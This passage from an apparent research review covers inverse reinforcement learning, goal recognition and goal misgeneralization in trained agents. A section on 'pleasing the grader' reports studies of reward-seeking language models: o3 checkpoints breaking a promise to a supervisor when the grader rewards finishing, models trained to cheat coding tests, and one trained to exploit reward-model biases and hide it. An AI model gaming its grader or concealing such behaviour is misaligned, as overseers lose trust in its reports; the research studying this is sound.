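In the next test, the original version of PointMaze, the expert had to pass the wall on the left. Fu and colleagues then changed the maze so that the only way past was on the right. Only agents trained on the state-only reward from adversarial IRL consistently reached the target. The rewards that depended on actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

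In the hardest test, they trained an expert to make the four-legged ant run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the altered body, an agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and one trained on the recovered state-only reward scored 130.3, or 41% as much. The second agent learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, so the recovered reward had captured the direction of travel. The policy GAIL learned with the intact ant scored −58.8, and the best result from an earlier adversarial method was −43.4.

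Gleave and colleagues' figures for the moved wall conflict with Fu and colleagues' success in the same kind of maze. Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason why results for adversarial IRL vary so much. Although they recommend PPO for recovering the reward, they argue that soft actor-critic is the better choice for training the fresh agent, because it explores more. They tested all four combinations on five transfers:

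- three between mazes with different walls
- one from the normal ant to the disabled ant
- one from the normal ant to an ant with legs twice as long.

Agents trained with soft actor-critic on rewards recovered with PPO performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all five tests. When PPO also trained the new agents, they did well in the simplest maze test but worse in the other four. In those four tests, the PPO retraining scores understated the quality of the rewards, since the same rewards gave good results with soft actor-critic. Rewards recovered with soft actor-critic transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new agents.

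Training time also matters. Zhang and colleagues treated the maze reward as learned after 4 million steps, but the ant reward was still changing then, so they waited until 9 million. From those points on, rewards saved at six different moments all transferred well. Researchers who stop early could easily conclude that the method doesn't work on the ant.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a condition on the environment under which adversarial IRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and let I be the identity matrix. For discount factors close to 1, the condition is that P − I has rank one less than the number of states. This condition can't be sufficient. Suppose that an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does. P − I then has rank 1, as required, but we can't tell from the agent's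 behaviour which room it prefers. P averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't show whether the expert could have moved differently. Fu and colleagues' original condition, that links in Cao and colleagues' sense connect all the states, correctly excludes this case.

### Results from 2026

Recent work measures transfer more precisely, though often with idealised experts. For each available environment, Villin and colleagues find the best policy under the inferred reward and measure how much less true return it earns than the best possible policy. They report the largest loss across these environments. They prove that if their algorithm chooses which environment to observe the expert in, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of observation, however many environments are available. In environments outside the available set, some error may remain however long the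 observer watches.

Their experts follow the maximum causal entropy model exactly, with a known temperature (α in the earlier formulas, up to notation). If an expert departs from this model, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error that is proportional to how suboptimal the expert is and doesn't shrink with more data.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error in a transferred policy. The reward can be wrong because demonstrations in the original environment were limited, and the planning can be wrong because experience of the new environment was limited. The paper also points out that researchers must choose a normalisation before they have a definite reward to transfer. Two teams with identical data but different normalisations could therefore transfer different rewards.

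Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, recover a reward in three stages, without training a policy and a reward against each other. The first stage fits a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions like the expert's. For a maximum causal entropy expert, the slope of an action's log-probability equals the slope of its soft Q-value, apart from a constant factor, so the fitted policy shows how Q changes from one action to another. The second stage estimates the one number this leaves unknown for each state, and the third computes the reward from the Bellman equation.

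That unknown number is the freedom that Cao and colleagues identified, so the recovered reward depends on how the second stage makes its choice. In tests on a maze, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand and a block-pushing task, the method trained two to three times as fast as the fastest alternatives in most settings and recovered rewards of similar or better quality. Chen and colleagues judged quality by how well the reward supported control in the maze and kitchen, and by how well it separated good trajectories from bad ones in the other two tasks. A reward can pass either of these useful checks and still differ from what the expert wants.

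### Picking the goal from a list

Goal recognition is an easier problem in which the observer already has a short list of possible goals and must identify the agent's goal from the beginning of its trajectory. Earlier methods based on reinforcement learning train one agent for each goal, then choose the goal whose agent behaves most like the observed one. These methods go wrong if the observed agent has habits that the trained agents lack.

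Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, replaced those agents with imitators. For each goal, they trained a policy to copy demonstrations from an agent pursuing it. They tested GAIL, adversarial IRL and behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each state. To classify a new trajectory, GRAIL compares each policy's predicted actions with the observed ones and picks the goal with the smallest average squared error. With adversarial IRL, it uses the policy and ignores the recovered reward.

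The benefit is greatest when an agent consistently prefers one of several equally good routes. In one grid, the agent always went north and then east to reach the first goal, but east and then south to reach the second. Starting east is equally efficient for both goals, so a method that assumes only optimality cannot infer the goal from an eastward start. GRAIL had learned that the agent never starts east when heading for the first goal, and all three versions classified every trajectory correctly from its first 20–40%. GRAQL, a rival method that learns Q-values for each goal, had an F1 score of about 0.3 to 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of a method's labels that are correct with the share of each goal's cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

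Elhadad and colleagues then tested shortest paths and clumsy ones, in which the agent made unnecessary turns before each move. With six possible goals, the F1 scores were:

| Behaviour and share observed | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Clumsy, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
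| Clumsy, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

When the agent was clumsy, GRAQL's score fell by 0.30 at the 30% mark, while the version with cloning improved slightly. With only two goals and optimal behaviour, GRAQL matched or beat GRAIL. Assuming optimality therefore does no harm when the agent is optimal, but it lowers the score when the agent's errors follow a pattern that the observer could have learned.

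Elhadad and colleagues wrote these grid paths by hand. Their only experts trained by reinforcement learning, using soft actor-critic, controlled a robot arm that reached for one of four targets. They gave GRAIL just 2% of each trajectory. All three versions of GRAIL beat DRACO, a method that trains a PPO agent for each goal, even without added noise. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, GRAIL improved the F1 score by up to about 0.4. Cloning did best at every noise level, while adversarial IRL and DRACO fell behind.

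GRAIL in effect learns its rationality model from reference agents with known goals. In these tests, the reference and test trajectories came from the same source, so the agents' habits matched. An observer of an unfamiliar network would have to train reference agents for every candidate goal and hope that they shared the network's quirks. GRAIL also returns a best match rather than a posterior with calibrated probabilities, so the observer can't tell a confident answer from a near tie.

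### When the expert has learned something else

All of these benchmarks treat the training reward, or the goal assigned to the expert, as the right answer, so they penalise a method that correctly identifies an unintended goal like the one in CoinRun. Suppose 3 out of 10 experts in a benchmark have learned an unintended goal. A method that identified every expert's actual goal would score 70%, while one that ignored the experts' behaviour and always guessed the training reward would score 100%.

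The transfer tests have a related problem, because they measure the behaviour of a new agent rather than the expert. Gleave and colleagues note that policies trained in the original PointMaze run straight into the wall after it moves. An observer who inferred the goal "reach the target" would pass the transfer test but wrongly predict that the expert will go round the wall, while one who inferred "follow the usual path" would fail the test but predict the expert's behaviour correctly. The expert may still have the goal of reaching the target but lack the skill to find a new route. The transfer score can't distinguish this from a goal of following the usual path.

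This hardly matters to designers who want a reward that produces useful behaviour. But observers who want to predict what a particular network will do need a benchmark that also compares the inferred reward's predictions with the expert's own behaviour in the altered environment. Researchers can also discard experts that fail to follow a target when it is moved, which makes the training reward a more reliable standard for judging inferred rewards.

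## When the learned goal is missing from the list of candidates

When GRAIL picked a goal from a list, the agent's real goal was always on it. Observers of an unfamiliar network can't assume this, because training may have produced a goal that nobody thought of. They also can't tell from the posterior that the goal is missing, because the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1.

### How the posterior behaves when every candidate is wrong

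Suppose an agent makes 100 separate choices between two actions, and each goal makes one action worth 1 more than the other. The observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 4, which takes the action its goal favours 98.2% of the time. The observer considers only goals A and B, but the agent pursues a third goal, C. The agent's choices go against C 2 times, against A 7 times and against B 12 times. Each choice against a goal lowers that goal's log-likelihood by 4 nats more than a choice in its favour, so the average log-likelihood per choice is about −0.1 nats for C, −0.3 for A and −0.5 for B.

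After 100 steps, A leads B by 20 nats, which means odds of e²⁰, or about 500 million to 1. After 1,000 steps at the same rates, the odds are about 10⁸⁷ to 1. C predicts the behaviour better than A does, by the same margin, but its prior probability is zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero however much data the observer collects. If the observer had given C a prior of one in a million, C would have been about 1,000 times as probable as A after the first 100 steps.

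Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), for a finite list it is enough that the divergences are finite, one candidate is closer than all the others, and every candidate has a positive prior. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that larger hypothesis spaces need further assumptions. These theorems cover independent observations from a single distribution. Successive steps in a maze are not independent, but an observer can apply the theorems to complete runs of a frozen network from the same starting conditions, which are.

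If two wrong candidates, A and B, are equally close to the learned goal, which one leads is a matter of chance. Suppose the agent acts against A's predictions on a random 7% of steps and against B's on a different 7%. Each such step shifts the log odds by 4 nats toward the other candidate. After 100 steps, the typical gap is about 15 nats, so the observer may well see odds of 3 million to 1 in favor of one candidate even though both are equally wrong.

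The closest candidate is also just the one that best predicts what the agent did in the states it visited, and it may misdescribe the agent's goal. In CliffWorld, for example, a narrower goal predicted the agent's behaviour better than its real goal did.

### Comparing the achieved likelihood with the expected one

The observer can detect the problem by comparing the behaviour with what an agent with goal A would do. Such an agent would act against that goal on about 1.8 of 100 steps.

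| Goal | Steps against it | Log-likelihood, β = 4 | Expected if the goal were true | Best-fitting β | Log-likelihood at that β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −29.8 | −9.0 | 2.6 | −25.4 |
| B | 12 | −49.8 | −9.0 | 2.0 | −36.7 |
| C (unlisted) | 2 | −9.8 | −9.0 | 3.9 | −9.8 |

A's log-likelihood is almost four standard deviations below its expected value, with a standard deviation of 5.3 nats. An agent that pursued A would act against it 7 or more times in only about one data set in 440. Comparing A with random guessing would not have revealed this poor fit, because guessing scores −69.3, which makes A look like a good explanation.

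Statisticians call this kind of test a posterior predictive check. In the version that *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) describes, the researcher fits a model to some of the data, uses the model to simulate new data, and counts how often the simulated data fit the model at least as badly as the held-out real data. The check needs no list of alternatives, so it can reveal that a goal is missing, but it doesn't suggest what that goal is.

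An observer who fits β must check more than the total likelihood. With β = 2.6, goal A predicts 7 steps against it in every 100, which is what happened, so the achieved and expected likelihoods agree. The pattern of those steps can still be evidence against A. Suppose all 7 happened during the 10 steps when a key was in view. If A were true and the steps against it occurred at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 130 million. The observer should choose such a pattern before looking at the data, or confirm it on new data, because almost any data set contains some striking coincidence.

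*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applies this approach to people and language models. The study simulated 2,000 complete data sets from the best-fitting model for each group and compared them with the real data on three statistics: how often participants chose to work, how often they switched and their average payoff. It counted a statistic as reproduced only if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages came within 0.05 of the observed one. Passing such checks is weaker evidence for a model than failing them is against it. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends the checks for finding gross misfits quickly but notes that a wrong posterior can pass them perfectly.

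A failed check doesn't show whether the goal or the rationality model is wrong. A network that pursues A but repeats one wrong turn seven times would also fail. The observer can test whether reference agents trained to pursue A fail in the same way.

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) instead uses an algorithm called PIRLO, which can reject candidates outright. It sorts rewards into those very probably compatible with the expert's behaviour, those very probably incompatible with it, and those for which the data are inconclusive. If every candidate is in the second group, the list is probably missing the expert's true reward. This conclusion still depends on the algorithm's assumptions about how the expert acts.

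### Goals that common reward classes leave out

In the simplest case, the list of features leaves out one that the agent's goal depends on. Arora and Doshi call this the problem of incomplete features, in which the observer must find the features as well as the reward function. Adding features is easy, but some will be correlated in the recordings, and the posterior will then spread over all the combinations of features that fit the data.

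Most reward classes also leave out goals that depend on history. An agent that patrols the five-cell corridor, walking from one end to the other and back, goes left half the time in each inner cell. A reward that depends only on the current cell and action therefore can't predict its direction there better than chance. Adding the last end visited to the state makes every step predictable and only doubles the number of states, from 5 to 10. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) lists methods that infer rewards with this kind of structure, including reward machines, which are small automata that keep track of what has happened so far. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states again. If the state includes the full history, no state recurs within a run, so a reward can be tailored to every step.

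An agent may also have different goals in different contexts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suggest that a language model may rely on signs of user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about how its work will be graded in tasks that resemble its training. They summarised this work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and reported it in full in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Allowing a separate goal for each context solves the problem only if the observer limits the number of contexts, because if every state counts as its own context, the observer can find a set of goals to fit any policy.

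### Pleasing the grader

A language model's grader is the automated process that scores its outputs during training. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from recordings of that behaviour. An observer who adds "get high scores from the grader" to the list of candidates also has to know what the model believes the grader rewards, because this goal can explain any behaviour if the observer is free to assume any belief.

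Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt was unreliable, because models may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the users as a test and wrote code in the style the users preferred.

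The experiment used two copies of each model, trained on different documents. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. An earlier version, whose documents described only one party's preferences, had failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law requires comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must agree and started using comprehensions.

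Boltzmann rationality helps explain why the two-copy design works. Let w be the value the model places on pleasing the grader, u the value it places on pleasing users, and c the value it places on using comprehensions for any other reason. The log-odds of using a comprehension are β(w − u + c) in the first copy and β(u − w + c) in the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2β(w − u), so c cancels even though the observer never identified it. A difference of zero can mean that the model cares equally about pleasing the grader and pleasing users, or that it cares about neither.

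To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please users was harder to identify on the other three sets of tasks, where its average gap slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

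The next tests used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
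|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning on either set of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its previous level, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. An effect common to both copies cancels in the log-odds gap, just as c does in the formula. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader also grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

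An independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the trained version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had separately noticed that its gpt-oss-120b version seemed to seek reward more strongly.

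These experiments measure one party's influence on the model relative to another's, so the list of candidates may still be missing one. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they did not test, such as OpenAI's written specification for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that focusing on models that care about reward in particular would miss nearby motivations that are at least comparably plausible. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

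Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a model that researchers could use to test other methods for finding such goals. The model was trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to conceal that it does so. Because this goal is known, researchers can check whether their methods find it.

### A low beta for every candidate

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used a low fitted β as a sign that the true goal may be missing from the candidates. Their robot computes a joint posterior over goals and values of β. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every goal, the robot concludes that none of them explains the behaviour well. The researchers fixed the size of the reward weights to make the values of β comparable.

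The researchers tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: the efficiency of the movement, and the cup's distances from the table and from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the right goal. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the model, the posterior spread out over all the goals at the lowest values of β.

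The warning failed when an unlisted feature was correlated with a listed one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was the reason. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and including them lowered the robot's confidence. The warning also gave a false alarm on a task that people found difficult. To keep the cup close to the table, they should ideally have lowered it immediately, but most lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations gave no clear answer even though the goal was on the list. Combining all 12 demonstrations identified the goal.

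With trained networks, a low β may mean that the goal is missing or only that the network is half trained, and a candidate may get a high β because it matches a feature that happened to accompany the real goal. The threshold for β also needs to be calibrated against reference agents with known goals. In the example with goals A, B and C, the best-fitting β for A is 2.6, which would be suspicious if the reference agents all had values near 4 but unremarkable if their values ranged from 2 to 5.

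Bobu and colleagues warn that richer hypothesis spaces make a missing goal harder to notice, because some candidate usually fits the evidence closely enough that the remaining error looks like slight noise. Only varied evidence reveals the problem, since each piece may fit some candidate even though no candidate fits them all.

### Wider reward classes and rewards written as code

An observer can start with a much larger reward class instead of watching for signs of a missing goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) compared a nonlinear reward with a linear one. New agents learned faster from the nonlinear reward, and the paper suggests this was because the method had added shaping. If so, the faster learning is not evidence that the larger class found a goal the linear one had missed. Neural networks can also learn reward features from raw images, but the benchmarks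 showed that the resulting rewards can be far from the true reward.

Rewards written as code are a more readable alternative. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write Python reward functions from examples of expert and random behaviour. An evolutionary search kept the programs that best separated the expert's states from the others, and the language model revised them using examples of where they failed. In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, eight expert trajectories per task were enough to produce programs that scored every expert state above every other state, including in trajectories held out from the search.

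Perfect separation did not always produce a reward that worked well in training. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in most tasks. When one reward had to cover many tasks, their success rates were 92% and 95%, respectively. But in a new task about opening a matching door, the rates were 35% and 79%. The program may have described the wrong goal or given too little guidance during learning, and the researchers did not measure its distance from the true reward. The method also performed poorly with a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers.

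GRACE adds only certain kinds of goals to the hypothesis space. Its programs receive only the current state, so they cannot express the patrolling agent's goal unless the state records where the agent has been. In BabyAI, GRACE treated only the last state of each expert trajectory as a success, which assumes that the agent stops when it achieves its goal. A language model may also be more likely to suggest goals that make sense to people than the odd goals a network might learn. Unlike a neural reward, a program is readable, so the observer can look for situations in which it makes a surprising prediction.

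GRACE returns a single best program, whereas *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) keeps several and weights each by its prior and by how well it predicts the agent's actions. These programs describe behaviour rather than goals, so they are devices in Orseau and colleagues' sense, but the same weighting could apply to reward programs.

The weighting matters because a rich enough class of rewards fits any policy. Suppose the 100 choices in the example came from 100 different states, and the observer adds a reward for every possible table of choices. One table matches all 100 choices, and its log-likelihood approaches 0 as β increases without limit, compared with −9.8 for C. Choosing by fit alone would therefore select this table, and the low-β warning would disappear. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ such tables, so sharing the prior equally among them gives each a log prior of −69.3 nats. Even if C has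 a prior of one in a million, or −13.8 nats, its posterior probability is still much higher than the table's.

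## Experiments with agents that learned an unintended goal

Researchers have trained many agents whose behaviour in new situations suggests a goal other than the training reward. These agents are a stricter test of goal inference than the usual benchmarks, because a method that always returns the training reward infers the wrong goal for them. In most of these experiments, the researchers only wanted to show that agents can learn an unintended goal, but they also recorded what the agents do when two candidate goals call for different actions. An observer needs this evidence to tell which goal an agent has.

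### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. When the coin was moved, agents that ran past it still dodged enemies and obstacles. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further.

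An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often such an agent would miss it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than this estimate, so the coin may have attracted them a little. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. When they varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

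Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner later ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Agents still relied partly on location if the cheese had varied within a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Collecting a key had never earned a reward by itself, so an agent can learn a goal that matches the reward only imperfectly, even during training.

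Shah and colleagues describe an agent from other researchers' earlier work that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When a new partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed and scored far worse than a random policy, although it was penalised for every wrong sphere and received its past rewards as an input. Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to produce this kind of failure, and warn that such examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

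*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still learned unintended goals. Agents were less prone to this when the training method chose levels where their return fell furthest short of the best achievable.

### Different goals in the actor and the critic

PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

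The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped there or turned back. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right", while the critic's estimates fit the goal "be at the wall".

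An observer would therefore infer a different goal from the critic's estimates than from the agent's actions. The inferred goal has to explain the actor's behaviour, because only the actor chooses the moves. The test also shows that "end of the level" covers at least two hypotheses, which predict the same actions until someone changes the wall.

### What moving the coin does to the posterior

On the training levels, each action has the same value whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level, so the likelihood ratio between the two goals stays at 1 however long the observer watches.

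Now suppose that the coin is on a ledge behind the agent, and the agent takes five more steps to the right. If "end of the level" gives each step a probability of 0.9 and "coin" gives it 0.2, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 ÷ 0.2)⁵ = 4.5⁵ ≈ 1,800

An observer who had favoured "coin" by 99 to 1, because it was the training reward, would now favour "end of the level" by about 19 to 1. If a noisier rationality model gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio would be only 7.6, and the same observer would still favour "coin" by about 13 to 1.

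Only steps on which the goals favor different actions provide evidence, so counting collected coins is a poor test. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between running right and jumping right. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking coins. In one recorded level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

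An agent's real goal may also be a mixture of goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early, which made further shields useless. It still collected some apples, but it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues likewise found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals.

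To allow for mixtures of goals, the observer can give each goal a weight and infer the weights. Varying the length of the detour to the coin would help. If an agent leaves its route for a coin two steps away but not for one ten steps away, the distance at which it stops making the detour indicates how much it values the coin.

### When incompetence looks like a different goal

An agent that seeks the coin will also keep running right if it doesn't notice the coin. Suppose the observer allows a 10% chance that a coin-seeking agent overlooks the coin on a given level and then acts as if the coin were at the end. The likelihood of the five steps under "coin" becomes 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.059, compared with 0.59 under "end of the level". The odds in favor of "end of the level" fall from 1,800 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

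Three such levels restore odds of about 1,000 to 1 if the agent overlooks the coin independently each time. But the network may be unable to recognise coins that are not next to a wall. If the observer gives that possibility a 10% chance, the odds stay near 10 to 1 however many levels the agent plays.

Langosco and colleagues built the distinction between goals and abilities into their definition of goal misgeneralization. Under this definition, the agent must earn a low reward in the new environment, and Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture must predict its behaviour better than the device mixture does. Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The candidate goals were every accessible square and the intended goal, wherever it was placed. The first two columns of figures are negative log-likelihoods in nats (lower is better).

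| Path | Agent | Device | Posterior for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separates the wandering path from the other three. It classifies the second and fourth paths identically, and only the reward earned shows that the second has the wrong goal. The same formulas give a posterior over individual goals, which should distinguish these two paths without the reward, but the paper does not report that posterior. The purposeful paths are shortest routes, so they don't show how well the method works when a network makes mistakes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low a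 reward has to be.

Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn the task there much faster than from scratch, for example with a little fine-tuning. When they flipped the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they classified this as a failure of capability.

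*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a readable decision-tree policy as a case of goal misgeneralization. The policy crossed its training grid but got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. It showed no sign of pursuing a different goal, so by Shah and colleagues' definition this looks like a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

Improving an agent's abilities could help to show whether it fails because of poor ability or a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment. A better model should make the agent less clumsy, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more effectively. An observer could therefore give a CoinRun agent more practice at recognising objects and navigating, without rewarding it for collecting coins that have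 been moved. If it then starts to collect them, poor ability is the more likely explanation for its earlier failures.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

An agent can also seem to prefer one object to another because it sometimes fails to see one of them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently preferring the original goal's colour to its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems about 20%.

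An agent with no preference would choose the gem 0.8 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 65% of the time if the two objects disappear independently and the agent goes to the only object it can see, or picks at random when it sees both or neither. An observer who assumes that the agent always sees both objects would take 65 gems in 100 choices as evidence favoring a preference over indifference by almost 100 to 1. The 89% is well above 65%, so shrinking the images probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

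Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this problem by using a 5 × 5 maze with clearly visible objects. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference, although they navigated just as well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it and others chose the gem.

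The explanation involves how screens encode colour, using separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that detects the yellow line through the red channel cannot find a green line that way, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel can find both. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. A human observer would naturally consider "yellow things" and "lines" as candidate goals, but "things that show up in the red channel" describes many of these agents better, and few observers would consider it.

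In a further experiment with a white line, one of 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. An observer who infers one network's goal therefore can't assume that another network from the same training process shares it. Reference agents are also harder to use, because each agent's learned goal has to be checked separately.

### Preferences of 298 maze agents

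Brown and Young studied agents' preferences on a larger scale and tried to predict them from the agents' training. Their agents were convolutional networks, a standard type for images, trained with PPO to reach an object in random 8 × 8 mazes. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and episodes ended after 200 steps. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), for 12 combinations.

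They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second object that was either red or black. They used the resulting 108 agents, 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage, to study the effects of training history. Another 190 agents trained in a maze with a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

For the tests, Brown and Young added the color green and two new shapes. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Training did not determine whether an agent trained on red crosses should prefer a red ring or a blue cross, so these tests have no intended answer and the only standard is the agent's behavior.

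Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent and assumed Boltzmann-rational choices:

P(A rather than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(V(B) − V(A)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter, repeating this until every pair had been held out once. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. This figure is an average over all agents and excludes near-ties. If the agents' preferences had been inconsistent, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could have predicted them this well.

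Averaging the scores over all objects with a given feature showed how much each agent valued that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another.

Goals learned in the first stage of training persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature. In those cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

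### Predicting preferences from training history

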